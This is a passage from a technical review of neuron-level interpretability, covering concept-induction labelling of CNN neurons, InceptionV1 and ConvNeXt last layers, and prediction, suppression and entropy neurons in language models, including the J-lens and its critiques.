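A fixed list of words also limits what a method can find. *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) used a much larger source of labels, a hierarchy of about two million classes drawn from Wikipedia. Concept induction, a form of symbolic reasoning, searches such a hierarchy for a class that includes one set of examples and excludes another.

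A longer study, *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023), applied this to a dense layer of 64 neurons in ResNet50V2, a convolutional network. The researchers ran 1,370 images from the ADE20K collection through the network and recorded each neuron's highest activation. Images that reached at least 80% of that maximum served as positive examples for the neuron, and images below 20% as negative ones. Neuron 1's maximum was 10.90, so its cutoffs were 8.72 and 2.18. ADE20K lists the objects in each image, and the researchers linked these to classes in the hierarchy. For example, *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) links the label "door" to the class "door". The researchers then searched for a class that fitted the positive images but not the negative ones.

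With two million classes to choose from, some will separate the two sets well by luck. If each had a one in 100,000 chance of doing so, about 20 would. Dalal and colleagues therefore treated a label as a hypothesis and tested it on newly gathered images of the concept, counting how many activated the neuron above 80% of its previous maximum. Luck in the original search would not improve a label's result on the new images. The researchers report that this procedure can automatically attach meaningful labels to individual neurons.

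The 80% cutoff is demanding. Neuron 1199 in AlexNet has a maximum activation of 95, and Monarchs activate it at about 39 on average, so a typical Monarch would fall far short of a hit. But a high hit rate is not enough to confirm a label. A neuron that fired strongly on every indoor photograph would have a high hit rate for "door", "lamp" and "ceiling". The label must also be tested on images without the concept, ideally similar ones, such as rooms with no door in view.

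Images between the two cutoffs belong to neither set, so the search ignores moderate activations. A label that fits a neuron's strongest activations could therefore be wrong for most of the others. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* also acknowledges that information may be spread over several neurons, and leaves such combinations to later work.

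### InceptionV1's last layer

Early work on InceptionV1 found readable neurons in the first layers and increasingly confusing ones in later layers. According to 高, researchers at the time thought people could understand only about 5% of the neurons in the last layer. Cammarata reports that 99% to 100% of last-layer neurons are easily interpretable in a modernised version of the same size, trained on the same data. He describes it as the first non-trivial network he feels he mostly understands, and has put it online for others to browse.

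高 blames the early result on weak tools and on the original architecture, which made the later layers "overflow". Engineers have since fixed the problem with ordinary improvements meant to help deep layers learn, not to make them readable. He gives ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network, as an example of a modern design in which over 99% of last-layer neurons are readable.

ConvNeXt differs from InceptionV1 in its nonlinearity, normalisation and filter arrangement, among other things, and it has shortcuts that carry activations past each block. Shortcuts are a plausible cause of clearer neurons. Without them, a layer has to pass on everything that later layers will need as well as compute something new, so its neurons may each serve more than one function. That would fit Cammarata's description of layers that overflow, but testing it would require adding shortcuts to InceptionV1 without changing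 anything else.

Changes that help a network learn do not always make its neurons more readable. Batch normalisation, which helps train deep networks, reduced the number of concept detectors that Bau and colleagues found in AlexNet. So the effect of modernising InceptionV1 on the readability of its neurons depends on which changes were made, and cannot be inferred from better learning alone.

Cammarata judged readability mainly from optimised images, using the same improved method that led him to reinterpret the cat-and-car neuron. "Easily interpretable" is still a judgement about whether the images make sense together, without the hit rates and false alarms that Gale and colleagues measured. His finding that the network stays readable across a 300-fold range of sizes rests on the same kind of judgement.

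### Depth, architecture or tools

Both the network and the tools changed between the 5% and 99% results, but some of Cammarata's other results help to separate the two effects. Cammarata reports that the new tools made the original InceptionV1 considerably more readable, so the old tools were part of the problem. They were not all of it, because the deep layers were still messy when Cammarata retrained the original architecture. The modernised network, examined with the new tools, was readable throughout.

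Depth alone doesn't explain why neurons are hard to interpret. If a network of the same size can have a readable last layer, distance from the input does not make neurons unreadable. AlexNet has only eight layers, yet researchers had already found neurons in its dense layers that respond to unrelated things, such as the one for yellow dogs and bathtubs. The evidence therefore favours architecture as the explanation, with the tools exaggerating the effect, although most of it rests on one researcher's judgement of one family of networks.

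Neural collapse could also make a last layer readable. A network that fits its training images better may collapse further, and InceptionV1's last layer has just enough neurons for one per class. If most of the readable neurons detected single classes, their labels would be correct but would add little to what the output scores already show. We would learn much more from neurons for features such as "seen from the front" or "sharp V shape", because many classes can share them.

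Gale and colleagues' measures could distinguish a neuron for one class from a neuron for a feature that several classes share. A neuron for one class should have an informedness close to 1 for that class. A neuron for a shared feature should have lower scores for each of several classes, and its activation should vary within a class depending on whether the feature is present. Researchers would need to measure this on new photographs, where collapse can be weaker.

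### An independent test

An outside group could draw random neurons from the last layers of the original and modernised networks and mix them. Raters who did not know which network each neuron came from would then describe them, using the old tools for some and the new tools for others. The missing comparison is the modernised network with the old tools. If its neurons were still readable with those tools, the architecture would be the main reason for their readability.

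The sample should also include output units, to measure how often raters miss a role that is certainly there, and random directions from the same layers, to measure how often they find a role in an arbitrary mixture of neurons. If 90% of random directions were readable, a finding that 99% of neurons are readable would mean little.

Each description would then have to predict the neuron's activations on new photographs, including near misses and photographs that activate it moderately. For a neuron described as "sharp V shape", the near misses might be cat faces seen from the side and cars with flat fronts. Repeating the training from several random starts would show whether the improvement is reliable, and adding the architectural changes one at a time would show what causes it.

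According to 高, Cammarata has said that it would not be hard to formally measure a network's cleanliness. He suggested controlling activations, cutting connections and searching for blind spots. Cutting connections would give more evidence of how the network uses a neuron. In the last layer, the weights alone would allow a first check. For example, a neuron described as "sharp V shape" should raise the scores of classes with that shape and lower the scores of round things.

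### Vision transformers

Even if the last layer of a convolutional network is interpretable, the last layer of a vision transformer may not be, because the transformer's output is a linear readout of the residual stream. An auditor should examine the neurons of the last MLP rather than the stream's coordinates, which Bağcı and colleagues appear to have split in DINOv2.

Where in the image an auditor reads a neuron also matters. A common vision transformer divides a photograph into 196 patches, adds one extra position, and computes the class scores from the final vector at that position alone. Attention moves information between positions, but in the last block it runs before the MLP, so the last MLP's activations on the 196 patches never reach the output. Someone who collected the patches that most activate one of that MLP's neurons could find a clear or confusing pattern that had nothing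 to do with how the network chooses a class. In versions that average all the patches before computing the scores, the neuron's activations on every patch can affect the result, so an auditor would need to read it across the whole image.

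## What neurons in the last layers of language models do

A neuron in the last MLP of a language model affects the output only by adding a multiple of its output vector to the residual stream. Researchers can therefore see from its weights which tokens it promotes, without running the model on any text.

### The direct effect on the logits

Write W_U for the unembedding matrix and r for everything else in the stream. Leaving out the final rescaling,

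logits = W_U (r + activation × w_out) = W_U r + activation × (W_U w_out)

The last term is the neuron's direct effect. W_U w_out is a fixed list with one score per token, and the activation multiplies the whole list. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, the vocabulary has three tokens and w_out is (1, 0.5):

| Token | Row of W_U | Score | Effect at activation 2 | Effect at activation −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
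| tea | (1, 0) | 1 | +2 | −1 |
| coffee | (0.8, 0.6) | 1.1 | +2.2 | −1.1 |
| car | (−1, 0) | −1 | −2 | +1 |

Only the differences between these numbers matter, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output. At activation 2, the logit for "tea" rises by 4 relative to the logit for "car", which multiplies the odds of "tea" over "car" by e⁴, or about 55. The odds of "tea" over "coffee" hardly change.

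Before the unembedding, the model divides the stream by its overall size. If that size is 2, all the effects in the table are halved. The order of the tokens stays the same, so most researchers leave this step out when they read a neuron's scores. But the size depends partly on what the neuron adds to the stream, and a few neurons affect the output mainly by changing that size.

### What activates a neuron and what it adds

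In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) described each neuron as a small memory whose input weights match a pattern in the text and whose output vector favours the tokens likely to come next. They tested this on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they compared the token its output vector favoured most with the token that followed the text that activated it most.

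The test compared one token that a neuron favoured with one continuation of a text. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the match rate rose quickly, to 3.5%, whereas guessing from the vocabulary of about 270,000 tokens would succeed 0.0004% of the time. Some neurons matched far more often. One favoured "each", and 68% of the 50 texts that activated it most continued with "each".

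Even a neuron like this rarely determines the prediction. A typical text activated hundreds of neurons in each layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top token was not the top token of any of its neurons.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, looked for concepts instead of exact tokens. Graduate students read the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each output vector and looked for patterns shared by at least four of them. One vector in GPT-2 favoured "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". The table shows the share of tokens that fitted some concept, not counting groups of punctuation and very common words for the real vectors:

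| What the students read | Wikipedia model | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Output vectors of single neurons | 55.1% | 36.7% |
| Random vectors | 22.7% | 16% |
| Output of a whole MLP layer | 19.7% | 11.8% |

The last row supports the case for neurons, since summing all the contributions in a layer made them harder to read. The random vectors are a weaker test, because they don't compare neurons with other learned directions. A later paper made that comparison and reported the result in its title, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

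The 2022 study also found that the strongest neurons in a layer mostly raise tokens' scores. When a leading candidate token lost its place, it was usually because other tokens' scores rose, and the strongest neurons did little to lower its score.

### Neurons that raise, lower or split sets of tokens

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues revised this account of the late layers in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024). They automatically sorted neurons by the shape of their token scores, as measured by kurtosis and skew. Kurtosis is high when most scores are close to average and a few are extreme. Skew shows whether the extreme scores are high or low.

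| Type | Shape of the token scores | Example from GPT2-medium |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | A few tokens far up (high kurtosis, positive skew) | Raises numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years |
| Suppression | A few tokens far down (high kurtosis, negative skew) | Lowers tokens that contain an opening bracket |
| Partition | Two large groups moved apart (high variance) | Raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers the rest |

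From about the middle of the model, prediction neurons became more common with each layer, but at the very end suppression neurons suddenly outnumbered them. The pattern was the same in five copies of GPT2-medium trained from different random starts, and largely the same in five Pythia models. The 2022 study counted the points where a token became the top prediction and stayed there, but only in layers before the last, which may be one reason it found so little suppression.

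Suppression neurons are easy to misinterpret from the texts that activate them. A neuron that lowers the scores of years fires far more often when the next token is a year. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate it most would wrongly conclude that it raises those scores. Gurnee and colleagues think that such neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain. Several prediction and suppression neurons often affect the same kind of token, so the model may be combining many imperfect signals into a better estimate.

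The sorting needs an extra step in newer models with gated neurons. The neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia are ungated, and their activations are never far below zero, so the sign of the skew shows whether a neuron raises or lowers the probability of its tokens. A gated neuron can do both, depending on the sign of its activation, as the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B does. Researchers can tell from its weights which tokens it affects, but they need its activations to tell whether it raises or lowers their probability.

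Neurons with such clear roles were also a minority. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one copy of GPT2-medium had a close counterpart in the other copies, by the researchers' chosen measure. Almost all of those in the later layers were prediction, suppression or partition neurons. Gurnee and colleagues took the small number as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for understanding most of what a network does. But two networks could divide the same work differently among equally interpretable neurons, so a neuron without a counterpart can still have a clear role.

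### Neurons that set the model's confidence

One neuron in the last layer of GPT2-medium had some of the largest weights in the model but almost no effect on the relative scores of tokens. This was odd because training penalised large weights, so weights this large should have been useful. Gurnee and colleagues suggested that the neuron worked through the final rescaling, and Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explained how in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*.

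The unembedding of GPT-2 Small computes each token's logit from a residual stream of 768 dimensions. About a dozen directions in that stream have almost no effect on any logit. Some neurons, called entropy neurons, have output vectors that lie almost entirely in those directions. Their output makes the stream larger, and because the model divides the stream by its size before the unembedding, all the logits shrink together.

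Suppose three tokens would have logits of 4, 2 and 0, and an entropy neuron then doubles the size of the stream:

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits without the neuron | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Probabilities | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| Logits with the neuron | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probabilities | 67% | 24% | 9% |

The model's favourite is the same, but it is less confident.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues set neurons to their average activations and measured how much the loss changed, then repeated the test with the divisor in the rescaling held fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, but it removed much or most of the effect for six entropy neurons. They found entropy neurons in GPT-2, Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

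Entropy neurons seem to protect the model against being confidently wrong. Language models usually make very confident predictions when a passage repeats, since they can copy what came next the first time. In an experiment that repeated a passage of 100 tokens, keeping one entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small from rising above its earlier average reduced the entropy of the model's predictions (a measure of how uncertain they are) by up to 70%. In ordinary text, the same neuron slightly increased the loss on correct predictions but prevented very large losses on some wrong ones.

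A second group, token frequency neurons, changes the model's confidence by making tokens more or less likely according to how common they are. One such neuron in Pythia 410M makes the model less confident by moving its predictions closer to the frequencies of tokens in the training text. It does this by making common tokens less likely, because on average the model predicts them more often than their frequency warrants.

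An entropy neuron has a clear role, which is to adjust the model's confidence in its next-token prediction. That confidence is a property of the coming output, so it counts as a feature. Many late neurons can be interpreted by the tokens they promote, but for an entropy neuron a list of those tokens would look meaningless, and a description of the texts that activate it most would miss its purpose.

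### Stages of processing

The shift towards prediction halfway through a model fits what happens when researchers remove or reorder layers. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models and swapped neighbouring ones, without retraining. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy, except that changing the first layer ruined the predictions. Swapping the last two layers was just as damaging in Pythia, but not in GPT-2. An earlier study, *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), had found that only the first layer was crucial.

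Lad and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to the stream after an earlier layer, as if the model stopped there. For the first half of the model, these early predictions hardly got closer to the final one. Together with other evidence, this led them to propose four stages:

| Stage | Where | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Combines neighbouring tokens into words and names |
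| Feature engineering | Up to about halfway | Works out properties of the text, with little progress on the next token |
| Prediction ensembling | From about halfway | Turns those properties into candidates for the next token |
| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | Removes features it no longer needs and adjusts the final probabilities |

Prediction neurons were most common about 85% of the way through the model's layers, and suppression neurons were most common in the final layers. The researchers note that the stages overlap and describe averages over many tokens, so a particular token may be processed differently.

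The third stage should involve many neurons at once. In a test of this, probes learned to tell from one or more of 32 prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL whether the next token would be "ing". The best single neurons were suppression neurons, but every probe that combined several neurons did better than any single one. Some combined probes also beat the model, although they had only two answers to choose from. The prediction therefore depends on several neurons, although each has an obvious connection to "-ing".

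These types are a minority of neurons even where they are most common. In Microsoft's Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer were prediction neurons and 25% were suppression neurons, several times the share in GPT-2 or Pythia. The automatic test only detects neurons with extreme scores, so some of the rest may have broader effects that are still interpretable.

### Reading earlier neurons with the J-lens

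A neuron's direct effect doesn't include what later layers do with its contribution. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026), is meant to correct for this omission.

Change the stream slightly at position t in layer ℓ, and the final stream will change at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the table of these rates of change. The J-lens averages it over positions and over 1,000 prompts:

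J_ℓ = average of ∂(final stream at position t′) / ∂(stream at position t in layer ℓ), for t′ at or after t

Multiplying a vector by J_ℓ and then by W_U gives a score for every token. The scores estimate which tokens the vector tends to make the model say, now or later in the text, across many contexts. Shone and Dunlap apply this lens to neurons' output vectors.

Suppose the score for "the" is the first coordinate of the final residual stream and the score for "Paris" is the second. A neuron in a middle layer adds (1, 0), which later layers turn, on average, into (0.2, 0.9). The neuron's direct effect seems to favour "the". The J-lens includes the later layers' average change, so it gives 0.2 for "the" and 0.9 for "Paris". No layers follow the last block, so the J-lens ranks tokens there in the same order as the direct effect.

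The averaging deliberately removes effects that occur only in particular contexts, but this is also a limitation. The J-lens paper also notes that each score belongs to a single token, so ideas that take several tokens are hard to see, and that the readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the model. The readings change in the last few layers. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five after being asked to introspect, the middle layers gave words such as "thoughts" and "halfway", while the final layers gave the next token.

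Other researchers have also found faults in the J-lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy gradients that spoil the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, fits a Jacobian to each group and largely discards the bad groups. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* reports that the J-lens did worse than the simple logit lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. These models are old and small, so the result may not carry over to Llama 3.1 8B, but it is a reason to check the lens on each model. According to *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, the lens will probably be useful for suggesting hypotheses but produce many false positives.

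### Two unrelated concepts at once

Shone and Dunlap used this reading to answer three common objections to neurons. The first is that a neuron fires on unrelated things. They answered that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases.

This claim covers only what a neuron does at once. A gated neuron could still add one concept when its activation is positive and an unrelated one when it is negative, since it would never add both at the same time. The result is stronger for a single pole, because the output vector never changes and a pole whose vector mixed two unrelated concepts would add both every time it fired.

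The figure also depends on what the lens can detect. A neuron that raised the token "bank" in both its river and money senses would probably count as contributing one thing, because the lens shows only the token. A weak second concept might not reach the top of the lens's token list.

Another method, ROTATE, suggests that single neurons can be broken down further. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) observed that neurons with one coherent concept have high kurtosis in their token scores. ROTATE rotates a neuron's weights to find directions with even higher kurtosis, which they call vocabulary channels. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B. The result would conflict with the 1% figure if the channels of one neuron were often unrelated, such as "coffee" and "tax" rather than "coffee" and "tea".

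### Does an output vector mean the same thing in every layer?

The second objection is that representations change from layer to layer. If they do, two neurons with the same output vector in different layers could have quite different effects, and researchers would need a separate dictionary for each layer. Shone and Dunlap tested this by moving neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

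This fits the layer-swapping results, since a model would be unlikely to work with its layers swapped if each layer used its own coordinates. It seems to conflict with the reason for inventing the J-lens, which was that earlier layers use different coordinates from the unembedding. Both can be true if the middle layers share one set of coordinates and the last layers translate it into another. A neuron's contribution could then keep the same meaning across the middle layers and still be unreadable by the logit lens.

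A claim about "most layers" allows exceptions, which are most likely in the first and last layers. The early layers are still assembling words, and their J-lens readings are noisy. In the last layers, a contribution has few layers left in which to affect anything except the next token. A vector that activates the concept of France when added in the middle of the network might only make the word "France" more likely when added near the end.

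### Facts spread over many neurons

The third objection is that no small group of neurons holds a fact. Shone and Dunlap largely accept this, but they find that the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact, and that the model retrieves it by several paths. A fact can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable. This would be very different from storing it in a pattern over hundreds of neurons unrelated to its subject.

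This result is more informative in the middle layers than in the last block. Suppose researchers pick the neurons that most raise the logit of "John". A neuron in the last block can do this only if its output vector favours "John", so it is bound to look related to the answer. The selection doesn't require a middle-layer neuron to represent the Bible or authorship. As with Cammarata's account of related concepts, it would help to know how often a judge connects randomly chosen neurons to the fact.

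Several paths would also make facts hard to delete. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

### Does the "John" neuron have one meaning or two?

A neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for a password cracker and for the author of a Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice only its negative pole has an effect. The vector it adds doesn't distinguish between the two Johns, so any later layer that uses this distinction must get it from elsewhere in the residual stream.

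Whether this counts as one meaning or two depends on the purpose. A person who saw the neuron fire would not know which subject the model was dealing with. That ambiguity matters to someone monitoring a model for hacking, but not to someone explaining why the model produced the word "John".

Both cases fit the description that the neuron fires when "John" is a likely next word. But someone could invent a similar description for any neuron that favours a token, so this one has to imply predictions that could fail. The neuron should also fire when the text calls for John Lennon's first name, and it should not fire when no John is likely. If it fired for only two Johns out of dozens, "likely next word" would be a poor description of what activates it, even though it would still be correct to say that the neuron favours "John" when it fires.

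Tigges and colleagues count a neuron's roles by its links to earlier and later neurons, which is sensible in the middle of a network. Near the output, fewer later neurons remain to distinguish those roles, so the neuron's effect on the tokens becomes more useful for identifying them.

### Are late neurons harder to read?

In 2023, OpenAI described the neurons of GPT-2 XL and scored the descriptions. Scores were worse for larger models, and the team suggested that later layers might be harder to explain. But the scores tested only descriptions of what activates a neuron. A neuron that makes one set of tokens more or less likely in many contexts would score badly even if its effect were clear.

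GPT-4 could see the token that followed each activation, so it had some chance of noticing a neuron that raises the probability of a particular word. But the model gives probability to several possible next tokens, and only one of them appears in the text. A neuron that raises the probability of "John" might fire before "the" in a sentence where "John" would have fit just as well. Entropy neurons are even harder to notice, because they respond to the model's confidence, which does not appear in the text.

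Hand-labelled results show no collapse in interpretability in the late layers. In the 16-layer model from 2020, of the texts that activated a neuron most strongly, annotators matched 65% to 80% to some pattern. Up to layer 9, the texts mostly shared surface features such as their last word. From layer 10, more of them shared a subject or a type of statement, which is harder to describe precisely. But the annotators found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, so these neurons were not simple when judged by their inputs. They also looked only at the strongest activations.

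The second reason is that descriptions of what activates a neuron are poor guides to what it outputs. In Anthropic's one-layer model, where every neuron is next to the output, Claude did little better than chance when it used such descriptions to predict which tokens a neuron made more likely. This could be partly because the descriptions were poor or because some neurons had no clear effect.

The evidence suggests that input descriptions make late neurons seem less interpretable than they are, at least for neurons that act on a recognisable set of tokens. It is less certain how many neurons do this. A fair comparison would take random neurons from every layer and score descriptions of them on how well they predict when each neuron fires and, separately, which tokens it makes more or less likely. If the first score fell towards the output while the second rose, the problem would be the use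 of input descriptions. If both fell, late neurons really would be harder to interpret. Entropy neurons would need a third test of whether a description predicts the change in the model's confidence.
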